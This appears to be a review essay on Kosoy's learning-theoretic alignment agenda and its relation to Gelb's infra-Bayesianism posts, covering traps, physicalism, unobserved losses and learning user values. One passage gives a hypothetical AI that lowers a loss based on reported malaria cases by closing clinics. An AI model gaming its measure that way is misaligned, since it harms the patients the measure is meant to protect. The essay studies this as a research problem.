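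She doesn't see how either approach could reproduce infra-Bayesianism's treatment of predictors or infra-Bayesian physicalism. Gelb's last post therefore explains a part of the theory for which the agenda has no substitute.

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb explains why predictors matter. An AI should make good decisions even in situations very different from its training, so alignment researchers may need to find an ideal decision theory that an AI can implement. Kosoy also applies the same model to games between AIs that run identical code, where each copy can treat the others as a predictor that knows its policy. If the copies have different roles, nature has to predict what the agent would do in every role before chance assigns them. A wrong prediction about any role might then be exposed, which keeps the problem pseudocausal. The best policy minimises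 the average loss over the roles, weighted by their probabilities under the agent's prior.

### Updating beliefs and saving computation

Gelb's agent chooses a complete policy before it observes anything, so it never has to revise its beliefs. A real system can't store an action for every possible history, so it has to keep a summary of the past, update it and work out the next action from that. The update rule in the 2020 posts, which keeps track of offsets, lets an agent do this without abandoning the policy it would have chosen in advance. Gelb explains which policy an infra-Bayesian agent should follow, but not how the agent could work it out one step at a time. The rule doesn't extend to the whole agenda, since Kosoy notes that physicalism doesn't really have an update rule.

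Computation is a more serious gap. The known algorithms with good regret bounds are too slow for large worlds. In a general Markov decision process, the time needed to find the best policy grows with the number of states, and a world of 20 objects that can each be in 10 states has 10²⁰ possible states. Kosoy thinks a realistic algorithm will have to exploit the structure of its environment.

Kosoy therefore wants a language that builds models out of parts. It has to be rich enough to describe the real world, but restricted enough that an agent can quickly find a good policy for any model in it. One candidate has two operations, one for combining processes that don't affect one another and one for combining processes that run on different time scales. The time needed to find the best policy then grows only polynomially with the length of the model's description. Around the end of 2024, Kosoy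 wrote that the general problem was still very much open. Her work on it led to a paper on what she calls ambiguous online learning, in which a learner may give several answers at once.

### When a mistake is permanent

Gelb shows that traps can make a class of environments unlearnable, but she doesn't say what an agent should do about them. Kosoy discussed this question with a critic when she published the agenda in 2018. Their example was a panel with two buttons and no way to tell which one leads to heaven, which is another form of HeavenHell and its opposite.

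Kosoy pointed out that the trap disappears if a fair coin inside the environment decides which button is which. Then there is only one environment, and each button has an expected loss of ½, so both have zero regret, even though the agent is just as likely to end up in hell as before. So whether something counts as a trap depends on whether the theory treats the uncertainty as ignorance or chance.

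She suggested that the real world may be learnable in layers. Evolution, humanity and individual people are successive learners, each more powerful than the last, and each starts with what the previous one learned. For example, people know that nuclear war is a bad idea without having to try it. The assumption would be that each learner knows enough about the next layer of dangers by the time it reaches them.

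The critic was not convinced, because most species have died out and people avoid nuclear war by thinking ahead. The critic also described an agent that gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial. If the agent learned by acting on hypotheses picked at random according to their probabilities, it would have a 5 per cent chance of starting a war in each learning period. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard that hypothesis first, but she only sketched how.

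The critic would rather give up guarantees of learning and choose a good prior. Kosoy objected that an agent with nothing but a prior can be paranoid. If it thinks lifting its left arm might well send it to hell, it never lifts the arm and never finds out whether it was right. Each objection seems right to me in only some cases, and neither side had a theory that covers all of them.

In 2023 Kosoy proposed starting from a policy known to be safe. By exploring the safe actions, an agent may discover that others are safe too, and exploring those may reveal more. One would then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could find this way. She admits that with a rich prior, the agent can at best be nearly sure that a new action is safe.

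### Caring about what one cannot see

Gelb defines loss as a function of the agent's history, so it depends only on the agent's own actions and observations. But people care about many things they never observe. Kosoy's examples in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* include the number of people who suffer from malaria. Suppose an AI is meant to reduce that number but sees only reports from clinics. If its loss is the number of reported cases, it can achieve a low loss by closing the clinics.

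The obvious remedy, defining the loss as the expected number of cases given everything the AI has observed, would allow the loss to be low even when many people are ill. Suppose no clinic reports any cases. The AI thinks it 90 per cent likely that nobody is ill, and 10 per cent likely that the reporting has failed and half the population is ill. Measured as a share of the population, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The AI gets this loss in both worlds, because its observations are the same. A theorem that guarantees a loss of at most 0.05 would therefore hold even where half the population is ill. Kosoy adds that different agents have different observations, so with losses of this kind one can't define what it means for an AI and a person to want the same thing.

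One of her two answers is to let the loss depend on hidden states. She would describe these states with the same kind of process as the crisp supra-POMDP in Gelb's fourth post, so Gelb supplies part of the language. But learning becomes harder, even in a world without traps. Suppose that one of two mosquito nets prevents malaria and the other is useless, and the AI never finds out who falls ill. It can change nets at any time, but it can't learn which one works from anything it observes.

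Her other answer is physicalism. A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe without giving any agent a special position, and specifies which computations the universe is running. The agent is one of these computations, and so is a person's mind. The loss depends on which computations are running, whether or not the agent can observe any sign of them. If having malaria affects the computations in a patient's brain, a physicalist AI's loss can depend directly on the patient's illness, so closing the clinics would not lower it. A doctor and an AI can also share a loss function even if they observe quite different things.

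Physicalism also changes what counts as a simple hypothesis. AIXI gives more weight to shorter descriptions of its own inputs, but physicists look for simple equations about particles and fields. Equations for the colours at each point of someone's retina would be very complicated.

The drawback is what Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, a "bizarre constraint" on values. A physicalist agent can't treat the running of a computation as bad in itself, so it could value healthy lives but not count suffering as a harm. This is a serious defect in a theory meant to represent human values. Around the end of 2024, Kosoy wrote that this had been by far the framework's biggest problem and that she had proposed a solution in a short post.

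### Learning what a user values

Gelb's agent starts with its loss function, so her posts don't address how an AI would learn what people want. Kosoy's proposal for this is *physicalist superimitation*, in which the AI works out what its user is trying to achieve and pursues the same goals more effectively.

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents in it.
2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
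3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user in each one.

The first step needs a test for agency. Kosoy's measure is high if a policy does well at some goal, given some beliefs, and the goal and beliefs take much less information to describe than the policy. This is also her reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued that one can't infer a person's goals from behaviour alone, because any behaviour is perfectly rational for someone whose only goal is to behave exactly that way. But such a goal takes as much information to describe as the behaviour, so it scores badly on Kosoy's measure.

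It is still unclear whether the measure would pick out the right goals. Kosoy conjectured that a perfectly rational agent's utility function is essentially unique, but later noted that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might be true. Another difficulty is that the AI can presumably infer a person's goals exactly only if the person already pursues them perfectly, in which case the AI can't pursue them any better. Kosoy's most promising answer is that the AI could have more computing power than its user.

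She imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person, who reads its output while it watches them through a camera. The AI could identify this person as the user because no other agent would affect it so quickly and directly, or be so quickly affected by it. The AI would learn only from the user's past, so it would have no reason to change the user into someone easier to satisfy.

The AI's beliefs, as well as its goals, have to suit the user. An ordinary agent may believe that it is in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence it, and act accordingly, while its user does not believe this. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly the same evidence would reach similar beliefs. A simulation of the AI's surroundings would have to include the user, so both would consider it about equally likely that they were in one. But this argument applies only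 if people are physicalist agents too, which she considers unclear.

In 2023 the proposal was still informal. Kosoy planned to solve the five problems first, then develop a rigorous toy model and a semi-realistic one, and then build a system. She would count a model as semi-realistic if people could implement it in a world where all other work on AI capabilities had stopped for a hundred years. She wrote that the case for the agenda doesn't depend on this proposal, because researchers could use the same theory to analyse other proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

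### Will the theorems reach real systems in time?

None of Gelb's theorems is about neural networks, and results like hers may never apply to systems built by deep learning. Kosoy thinks it plausible that such systems already learn with something like the prior she is looking for, one that is simple and rich and takes little computation to use. This link between the agenda and current AI systems is a reasonable guess, but no theorem supports it yet. If it is right, a theory of deep learning would be another way to find the prior. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, which underlies one approach to such a theory. But Kosoy gives this direction low priority, because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough could make AI more capable as well as better understood. She leaves open whether the system at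 the end of her plan would look much like deep learning.

The critic of the 2018 agenda doubted that learning theory would directly produce an algorithm anyone would happily trust with big decisions, but thought it might help people choose a good prior. Kosoy had said earlier in the exchange that even if regret bounds had no part in defining intelligence, they would still help guarantee that human knowledge and values carry over to an AI.

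Reviewers of the 2023 report disagreed about what automated research would mean for the agenda. One liked the agenda but thought work in the tradition of AIXI was overrated compared with plans to have AI systems do the alignment research. Another thought it was underrated because someone has to decide what those systems should work on, and Kosoy's problems are a good candidate. Automation would probably help more with the proofs than with the assumptions, because a computer can check a proof, but people would still have to judge whether the real system fits the model.

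Gelb's posts may help the agenda most by making it much easier for a mathematician to start work on it. Around the end of 2024, Kosoy still considered the number of competent researchers the bottleneck. She says the agenda has many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. For that reason, she disagrees that it fits the argument of Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, that adding more people to an alignment programme doesn't speed it up much. Kosoy has also continued to train people herself, with lectures on learning theory in 2025 and a call for mentees in January 2026.

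Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come soon enough. She saw "a lot of work and perhaps not that much time".
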